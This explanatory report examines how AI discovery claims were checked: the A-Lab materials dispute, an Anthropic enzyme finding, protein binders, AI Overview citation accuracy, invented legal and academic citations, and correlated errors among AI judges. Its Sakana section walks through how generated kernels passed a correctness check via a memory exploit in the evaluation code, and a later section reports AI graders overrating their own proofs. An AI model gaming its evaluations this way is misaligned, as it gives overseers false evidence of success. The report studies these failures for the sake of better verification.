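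X-ray data can fit the predicted material well even when the sample is a different material. Suppose the calculations predict a compound in which layers of metal A and metal B alternate, 4 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The structure repeats every 8 ångströms, so with a common X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms the first peak is at 5.5° and the second at 11.1°. Now suppose the powder contains the same metals in the same proportions, but mixed at random. Every layer is the same on average, so the structure repeats every 4 ångströms and the first peak is at 11.1°. The ordered material has all the peaks of the mixed one, plus extra peaks such as the one at 5.5°. Only the extra peaks distinguish the two materials, and these are weak if the two metals scatter X-rays about equally. The shared peaks, however well they fit, have a likelihood ratio close to 1 between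 the ordered and mixed materials.

Whether a product is the predicted compound or a disordered version of it matters because chemists may have known the disordered version for decades. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed all the reported products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They also judged that automated fitting of diffraction data was not yet reliable.

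Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction* in *Nature*. They acknowledged the concerns about identification and novelty, and explained that the compounds were new to the prediction platform but not necessarily to science. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and concluded that the platform had been right about 36 of the 40 reported successes and that the other four were inconclusive, so they removed those four from the total. Referees reviewed the reanalysis. The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel" and is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

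The critics largely won the argument about novelty, but the authors still defend most of the identifications. Outsiders will find the dispute over identifications harder to judge, because both sides were interpreting the same kind of data and the authors did the reanalysis themselves. Neutron diffraction can distinguish many metals that look alike in X-ray diffraction, so it would probably be more informative than analyzing the X-ray patterns a third time.

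### Programs that seemed 100 times faster

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system uses language models to write *kernels*, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, and keeps improving the versions that do best. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 401*, Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. Sakana published a paper, a leaderboard and an archive of the kernels.

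Users of the social network X ran some of the kernels and got very different results. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, wrote that the original code was subtly wrong, and that two benchmark runs with wildly different results should have made the company stop and think.

Sakana conceded the point within days. In the statement preserved on the page *AI CUDA Engineer*, it thanked a user called main_horse for testing the kernels. It said some kernels had avoided the correctness check because the system had found a "memory exploit" in the evaluation code. Sakana also apologised and promised to revise the paper and its results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) includes the admission as an update.

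An exploit of this kind can work as follows:

1. The evaluation computes the correct answer with PyTorch and then releases the memory that held it.
2. The new kernel receives the same memory for its own output.
3. The kernel writes little or nothing there, so PyTorch's answer is still in place.
4. The evaluation compares the two answers, finds no difference, and records a very short running time.

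This could have happened without any intent on the system's part. Suppose that one candidate kernel in 1,000 happens to use such a loophole and so appears 100 times faster. A search through 3,000 candidates will include at least one such kernel with probability 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰), and because the search keeps the fastest kernels, it will rank that one first. A test that is adequate for checking a single program can therefore be inadequate for picking the best of thousands.

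The exploit gave the AI's programs some control over Sakana's evaluation, which had looked like independent evidence because people were responsible for it and the language models were not supposed to influence the result. Running the kernels in a different test environment removed that control, which is why users with no special access could find in days what the company had missed.

### A CRISPR-like system in viruses

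On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its AI had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of *phages*, viruses that infect bacteria. The system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats lie beside the enzyme's gene. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

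The repeats resemble a CRISPR array, which in bacteria stores short sequences that guide an enzyme to particular stretches of DNA. Biologists turned this mechanism into a tool for editing genes.

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptase systems. One agent planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed it. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read. ART came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading raw DNA noted that it could see the repeats "by eye". The agent then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

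Whether the system exists, what it does, and who deserves credit for it are separate questions, and the evidence for each is quite different.

*Its existence* is well supported. Other biologists can look up the enzyme's gene and check whether the repeats are beside it, because Claude did not write the DNA sequences. Anthropic's scientists also found that the array is active, meaning that it produces distinct short RNA molecules. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these molecules made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Some of the best support comes from Anthropic's main critic, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, whose complaint makes sense only if the repeats are real. He told The New York Times that his team had known of them for more than a year.

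ART's function is unknown. In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues suggest that the various RNAs direct the enzyme. But they have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. The main argument for an interesting function is an analogy. According to Anthropic, only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA.

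The resemblance to CRISPR is a good reason to do experiments, but it's weak evidence about how they will turn out. The agents searched thousands of candidates for anything unusual, and a resemblance to the most famous system in the field was likely to stand out. ART's arrays also lack the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR. Biologists could purify the enzyme and see whether it turns the short RNAs into DNA, or delete parts of the system from a phage and see what goes wrong. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results do not demonstrate gene editing. *Media Monitor* (2026) relays another biologist's complaint that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

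*Novelty and credit* are the most disputed. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase but knows of no published work describing the whole system. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre's team first came across the enzymes in 2022, nicknamed them "jumbotrons" and studied them for four years without publishing. Mestre told CNN that the two groups had made "essentially the same finding".

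Both accounts can be true, because someone can know a result before it is published. A literature search like Claude's would not have found the Copenhagen work. Dated drafts could show that Mestre's team had the result first, but as of mid-October no outsider had been able to compare the two sets of evidence.

Mestre had also shared unpublished material with Claude, including drafts of his dissertation. In September he worried that Anthropic had used such material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team could not see them. By October he was not accusing the company of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He found it more plausible that the search had drawn on far more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

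Anthropic's announcement limits the human contribution to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to the technical report, the agents first searched without human intervention, and then the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. These statements are roughly consistent if "found" means noticing the repeats, but less so if it includes establishing that they were worth a paper.

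Outside opinion is also divided. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thinks such systems are very good at grunt work when experts direct it, and pointed to the expertise behind this paper, four of whose six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real change, because the agent received only a broad instruction and decided for itself what mattered.

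Yoon and colleagues cite transcripts in which Claude examines the DNA and recognises the repeats. The transcripts are fairly good evidence of how the agents came to report ART, but they can't show where the model's background knowledge came from. An explanation written by the model couldn't show that either. Finding out would require examining the training data, which Anthropic controls. Outsiders could settle much of the dispute by inspecting the training records and the full transcripts, which would not require any biology.

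### Protein designs tested by outside laboratories

AI did better in protein design. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes using two Claude models to design *binders*, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target. Each design amounts to a hypothesis that the protein will bind to its target, and a laboratory can test it.

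The models worked for one or two days with specialised design software and almost no human help. They chose where on each target the proteins should attach, generated candidates and screened them by computer. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and tested whether they bound to the targets.

Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. Anthropic puts the usual rate in such campaigns at 10% to 15%, but that figure comes from a public database with different targets and methods. Adaptyv Bio's competitions provide some closer comparisons. When Claude Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, 40% of its designs for the protein RBX1 bound, compared with 3.7% of the human participants' designs. Its top-ranked design also bound more strongly than the winning entry.

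The same figures show why the laboratory work was necessary. Claude had already screened these designs and picked them as promising, yet 966 of the 1,320 did not bind. A reader who accepted its selection as proof would have been wrong almost three times out of four. This is not a mark against Claude, since designers expect most candidates to fail. The success rate also varied enormously between targets. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein had confirmed binding, which no one could have predicted from the average.

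Anthropic did not produce the measurements, so they are much better evidence than its own assessment would have been. But it chose the targets, and it left out a sixteenth target because that protein clumped together and gave inconclusive data. The results have not yet been repeated. Anthropic planned further experiments to confirm the hit rates and binding strengths, and it released its prompts, designs and data so that other laboratories can also try to confirm them.

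Adaptyv Bio, in its own account, concludes that Claude is at least expert-level at running protein design tools, but answers "not yet" to whether AI can now solve all diseases. The 354 positive tests support the claim that these proteins bind. They would be very weak evidence for a claim about treating patients, because binding is only an early step towards a drug.

Anthropic's second test in the same article is closer to the disputed step at the A-Lab because it involves interpreting measurements. Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw files for one chemical sample and calculated a purity of 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. Claude also proposed adding heavy water to identify which peaks came from hydrogen atoms attached to nitrogen or oxygen, a check the laboratory had run independently. It first concluded that all four suspected peaks had vanished, then rechecked the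 data and found that only two had. This is encouraging, but a single routine sample can't show how the model would handle a pattern that two different materials would both produce.

### What reading could have found

The cases differ in how far a careful reader could have got without data, a rerun or an experiment.

| Case | What reading could reveal | What required more | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
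| A-Lab | That known compounds resembled some "novel" ones, after a literature search | Diffraction data, to see which structures the peaks supported | The authors narrowed the claim of novelty and withdrew four successes |
| AI CUDA Engineer | That the speed gains were suspiciously large, and perhaps the flaw in the code | Rerunning the kernels, to measure their real speed | Sakana admitted the exploit and promised to revise its results |
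| ART | That nobody knew the function | Experiments on the enzyme; Mestre's drafts and Anthropic's records | Neither the function nor the credit was settled by mid-October |
| Protein binders | Very little about which designs would bind | Laboratory tests | The tests confirmed 354 designs and failed to confirm 966 |

Reading was most useful for showing that a claim went further than its evidence. Anyone who read Anthropic's technical report could learn that ART might not edit anything, and an expert could suspect from the text alone that a simple program would not run a hundred times faster than PyTorch. But reading could not establish the program's true speed or separate the 354 binders from the rest.

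Outsiders could sometimes test a claim without new experiments. Leeman and colleagues needed the A-Lab's existing measurements and a good knowledge of crystals, and Sakana's critics needed a graphics chip. Both checks were possible because the developers had published enough detail, and Sakana's claims would have been much harder to refute if it had kept its kernels secret.

These cases can't show how often AI discovery claims are wrong, partly because people write about claims that are spectacular, disputed or wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI discovery claims are false, and that half of the false ones become well known but only 2% of the true ones do. The public then hears of 25 false claims and 19 true ones, and might conclude that most AI discovery claims are wrong, when only 5% are. The error rate can also look too low if companies announce their successes and nobody checks them. To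 estimate the rate, somebody has to choose the claims before knowing how they will turn out, as *Into the Unknown* did.

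## Observations of whether people check

Outsiders tested the A-Lab's compounds and Sakana's kernels because the claims were famous. Most AI output gets no such attention, so checking it is left to the person using it. Records of ordinary use suggest that people rarely check.

### How often people open the sources

The best data concern Google's AI Overviews, summaries that usually appear above the search results and link to web pages as sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used browsing records from 900 American adults, who let an app record the pages they visited in March 2025. Pew repeated their 68,879 different searches in April and found that 18% produced a summary. People clicked one of the summary's sources in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits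 to results pages without a summary.

The 1% may be slightly too low. Pew collected at most three sources per summary, so it missed clicks on any others, and the summaries it collected in April may have cited different pages from the ones people saw in March. Logs also can't show whether summaries cause people to click less. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the difference in ordinary clicks remained after they allowed for the wording of the searches and each person's habits.

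An experiment has since shown that Overviews cause people to click through to fewer outside websites. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used Google's chatbot-style search. When a search triggered an Overview, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose Overviews were removed. Those who saw the Overview opened no outside site in 72% of these searches, compared with 54% for those who didn't. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically.

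Agarwal and Sen report in an article on the experiment that links inside the Overviews received about 8% of all clicks. That is roughly 3 to 10 clicks per 100 Overviews, depending on whether the 8% covers only searches with an Overview or all searches. This is higher than Pew's figure but still low.

None of these figures measures how often people check. Someone who wants to know when a match starts may have no reason to check, and someone who clicks may only want more detail. Without a summary, people have to open a page to get any answer, so the extra clicks in the experiment were not necessarily checks. But people do have to open a source to compare a summary with it. Even in a laboratory study of chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), only about 12% clicked on ChatGPT's references, the highest rate for any system.

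### Whether the sources support the claims

A citation that nobody opens serves as one of the AI's own justifications. It makes an answer look well supported, but the reader is relying on the AI's claim that the cited page supports it. If cited pages always supported the answers, readers would lose little by not checking them.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) measured how often claims in Google's AI Overviews match the pages they cite, and is the source of the figure of 11% of 98,020 claims. In March and April 2026, the researchers entered 55,393 popular searches, split the resulting Overviews into single claims, and had an AI model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages.

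| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported, at least in broad terms | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024 (one page gives 2023) |
| Cited pages contradict the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit) |
| Cited pages do not address the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on the website AXS |

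Human annotators agreed with the model on 98 of 100 verdicts. An unsupported claim can still be true, as the one about tickets may be. But the average Overview contained 13 claims, so it had about 1.4 that its sources did not support.

The cited websites were on average more credible than the ordinary results on the same page, but Xu and colleagues found that a source's credibility was largely unrelated to whether it supported the claims. A reader who recognises a respected newspaper among the links therefore learns little about whether the newspaper reported what the Overview attributes to it. About half of the searches were about sports, so the rates may differ for medical or legal questions.

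For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, more than double the share for any other assistant, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing. These percentages are for whole answers, so they aren't comparable with the 11%, which is for individual claims. If each of 13 claims in an answer had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, only 22% of answers would be fully supported (0.89¹³).

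*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 of the Overviews (9%) cited no sources. These tended to answer longer, more complex and riskier questions, which readers have the most reason to check. The other Overviews cited 8.5 sources on average, more than most people would want to read.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations, and their opponents may check them too. Even so, *Mata v. Avianca* was one of the first of many such cases. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800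 involve licensed lawyers, as *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes.

The number of cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Some of the fall may be due to delay in finding cases. If cases were spread evenly within each quarter, the current figures imply about 1,630 up to 17 May, but the list had only 1,455 then. Charlotin evidently found many of them later and will probably find more from recent months. The list also can't include inventions that no court noticed.

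Counts for Britain are smaller. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), lists 100 cases for the whole United Kingdom, including suspected ones.

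In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue the prosecution of a boy for something he allegedly did at the age of 11. Her written record cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision, *R v J*, three times. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that The Guardian understands the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision to continue six days after it was made. The boy's lawyers discovered the error after they received the record in October.

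The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error had not affected the outcome. The prosecution service had already put a fictitious case before that court on an earlier occasion, according to Rose (2026) in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*. Judges in other cases have issued warnings or fines, and American appeals courts now quote Judge Castel's remark that a fake opinion is not "existing law". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule change at one court that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

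Anyone can do the first half of that check in seconds. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that Hicks writes for, runs a free tool that looks up a citation and opens the case if there is one. A version for developers can check every citation in a document against a database of more than 18 million citations.

Checking that a case supports a claim takes longer than checking that the case exists, because somebody has to read it. In a Delaware dispute, opposing lawyers complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer responsible admitted using AI and filed a correction, but Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the correction only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place. Even specialised legal research tools made errors in 17% to 33% of their answers, according to a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library.

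### Invented references in papers and consultants' reports

Academic papers contain the same kind of error. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Preprint screening and the journals' publication process caught only a fraction of them. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 invented citations in about 50 of the 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers it had scanned. Those were only about 1% of the papers, but all of them had passed peer review.

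Consulting firms, whose business depends on a reputation for careful work, have made similar mistakes. In October 2025, KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* says that GPTZero examined the report in June 2026 and concluded that only five of its 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. City AM describes the other 40 titles as fake, but some may be garbled references to real documents, since GPTZero's researchers complained of paraphrased titles and topics listed as authors, according to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*.

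The report also made false claims about the use of AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and two transport operators. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says that all four disputed the claims and that the Financial Times verified the errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that it is still unconfirmed how much of the report an AI wrote.

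EY Canada withdrew a 2025 report in May 2026 after an investigation found problems with up to 60% of its references. According to AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial*, the report's summary valued unused loyalty points at $60 billion to $100 billion, while later pages valued them at more than $200 billion. A careful reader could have noticed that contradiction without any outside source. Pasting each cited title into a search engine would have been enough to raise suspicion about the citations in both firms' reports and in the papers. Checking the claims about UBS and the others took more effort, because somebody had to ask the organisations.

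### What skilled checkers do

Professional fact-checkers look up what other sources say about an unfamiliar website before reading it closely. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. In one task, participants compared an article by the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body, with one by the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that had broken away from it. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, as did half of the historians, but most of the students preferred the College.

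The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and judged its logo, web address, layout and references, all of which the site's owner controls. The fact-checkers glanced at the page, then opened new tabs to see what others said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. It gave the fact-checkers better answers in much less time. The historians were experts at analysing documents, so their poor results are hard to blame on carelessness or lack of education.

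Students can learn lateral reading in class. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg and colleagues, 2022) studied 499 high school students and found that those who took six lessons in it became significantly better at judging online material than those in ordinary classes. Brodsky and colleagues (2021) found the same among college students, comparing 136 who had practised lateral reading in a civics course with 94 who had not. In both trials, though, the students knew they were supposed to evaluate something, so the results don't show whether they check when nobody has asked them to.

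The method also needs some adjustment for AI chatbot answers. These usually have no author or organisation to look up, so the reader has to search for the claim itself. But Aslett and colleagues reported in 2024 that searching online for information about false news stories made people more likely to believe them, particularly when the search returned unreliable pages.

### What people say they do

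Surveys suggest that programmers check AI output more than the search data indicate people do, but that many don't always check code they don't fully trust. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers that the software company Sonar published in January 2026, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from publicising this gap.

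Even the 48% may be too favourable, because "checking" can mean reading the code. In an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers who read AI-written assertions missed half of the wrong ones. People also misjudge their own work with AI. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

Agarwal and Sen collected data on both attitudes and behaviour, though not from programmers. Before the experiment, participants' trust in AI-generated information averaged only about 3.4 out of 5. The group that saw Google as usual still opened no outside site in most searches with an AI Overview. This doesn't contradict their ratings, since they weren't asked whether they checked, but lukewarm trust is evidently a poor sign that someone will check.

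### Why people do not check

When an AI has usually been right, checking its claims feels like a waste of time, and often it is. Suppose 1% of an AI's citations are invented and each citation takes two minutes to look up. Finding an invented one then takes 200 minutes on average, which is hard to justify when choosing a restaurant. Checking is easier to justify for a court filing with 30 citations, which takes an hour to check and has a 26% chance of containing at least one invented citation (1 − 0.99³⁰). As models improve, each error takes longer to find, so people may check less just as the remaining errors become harder to see.

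The time needed to check an answer matters even when a person has doubts, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found when they made the AI's answers to mazes easier to check. Small obstacles on the screen can matter too. On a phone, an Overview may show no sources until the user taps "Show more", and in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page.

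Fluent text gives readers little reason for suspicion. In the laboratory study of chatbot references, people often agreed with an answer without looking at its sources and were highly satisfied with it. They did the same when a system's references were less accurate, so their satisfaction did not depend much on whether the references were right.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that whether people verified a chatbot's answers depended most on their own tendency to check, whatever the context. Among the other factors, existing trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor. People with high trust checked less, and when they did check, they were more open to using another AI. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot turned to other kinds of sources. Knowing more about chatbots did not make people check more often, though it seemed to affect how they judged what they found.

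*Lack of access* makes some checks difficult. Free tools now show whether a court case exists, but finding out whether a later court has overturned it usually requires a paid subscription, and many state court filings are still missing from the free collections. Academic articles can be behind paywalls, although searching for the title is usually enough to show that an article exists.

English appeal judgments are free to search online, so lack of access does not explain why the invented case in the boy's prosecution went unchecked. The chief prosecutor who confirmed the decision may have assumed that the colleague who wrote the record had looked the case up.

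## Measurements of how independent the checks are

A second approval adds nothing if the second person assumes that the first did the checking, as may have happened with the two prosecutors. Two checkers who never communicate can also miss the same error, because they learned the same false fact or find the same wrong argument convincing. The more often checkers miss the same errors, the less a second check adds.

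### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss an error with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The probability is higher if they tend to miss the same errors. When both have the miss rate *p*, the correlation between their misses is

ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two checkers always miss the same errors. Rearranging gives

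P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of errors, three times the 4% expected if they were independent. Out of 100 errors, the first checker misses 20, and the second misses 12 of those 20, or 60%.

A partly dependent check is still useful, since the second checker catches 8 of the 20 errors that the first one missed. Suppose half of an AI's outputs are right and both checkers accept every right one. An output then has an 83% chance of being right if one checker has accepted it, and 89% if both have. If the checkers were independent, the second figure would be 96%. Dependence makes a second check less valuable, and sometimes makes a weaker but more independent checker the better choice. A second checker who misses 40% of errors, independently of the first, would leave only 8% undetected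 (0.2 × 0.4), compared with 12% here.

For larger panels, researchers often report the effective number of independent checkers, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of checkers and ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.5, ten checkers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than 2. This number measures how much averaging reduces random variation, but it can't be used to predict how often a majority vote will be right.

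### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree mostly because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

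For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81% of them. If they agree on 87% instead, the score is 0.3. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model gives to each option as well as its final choice. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models had more overlap in their mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

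Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. The random baselines are somewhat too low because some wrong options are tempting to almost anybody. This matters for explaining the overlap, but not for someone relying on a second model to catch errors, because both models can make the same mistake whatever the cause.

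A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Other studies calculated ordinary correlations for AI judges. The judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) chose the better of two replies. Those in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to check product data, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined juries in which every vote came from the same model. To make the correlations easier to compare, the last column below applies the formula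 to checkers who each miss 20% of errors. The figures in that column are not results from the studies.

| Judges | Study | Correlation of errors | Errors that two would both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leading model and one weaker open-weight model | Hossain and colleagues | 0.07 | 5% |
| Five open-weight models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.20 | 7% |
| Models from different families | *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 9% |
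| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 10% |
| Models from the same family | *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 13% |
| One model, several votes | *When the Judge Changes* | 0.66 to 0.97 | 15% to 20% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs of replies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one judge alone. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of these shared errors, because accurate judges would all appear wrong on the same pairs. Changing up to 10% of the key's labels at random barely affected the correlation among ten weaker judges, but mistakes in the key would explain a larger share of a very accurate judge's few errors.

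Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people. A third of the items were those that people disagreed on most, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

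Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These are correlations between the sizes of numerical errors, so they can't be used in the formula for missed errors.

Better models tend to make more similar errors, but programs are the main exception. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict, but the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, perhaps because the stronger models avoided simple mistakes that weaker models share. The evidence that better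 models make more similar errors is therefore good for multiple-choice questions and comparisons of replies, but it may not extend to code.

People working independently can also make the same mistakes. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program, and their versions often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs and a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

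Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to determine whether a circle of a given size could cover three points, but many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.1), that circle has a radius of about 20, but a circle with a radius of 2 covers them. Programs in three languages, written by agents from different companies, contained this mistake.

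Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failed inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but some groups of three failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their members had the same fault.

### AI graders and their own work

A model that checks its own work is an extreme case of dependence. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the grading system ProofGrader, experts scored 435 proofs by three AI models on a scale from 0 to 7. Three AI graders then scored proofs from each of the three models, using reference solutions and marking schemes. The table shows how far each grader's average score was above or below the experts'.

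| Grader | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini and R1 overrated their own proofs, while o3 underrated its own. But R1 overrated Gemini's proofs almost as much as its own, and Gemini's were the only proofs o3 overrated. Gemini therefore seems to overrate its own proofs partly because they look better than they are to any grader, and self-preference can explain at most the rest. Still, each grader's errors, in either direction, were largest on average for proofs by its own model.

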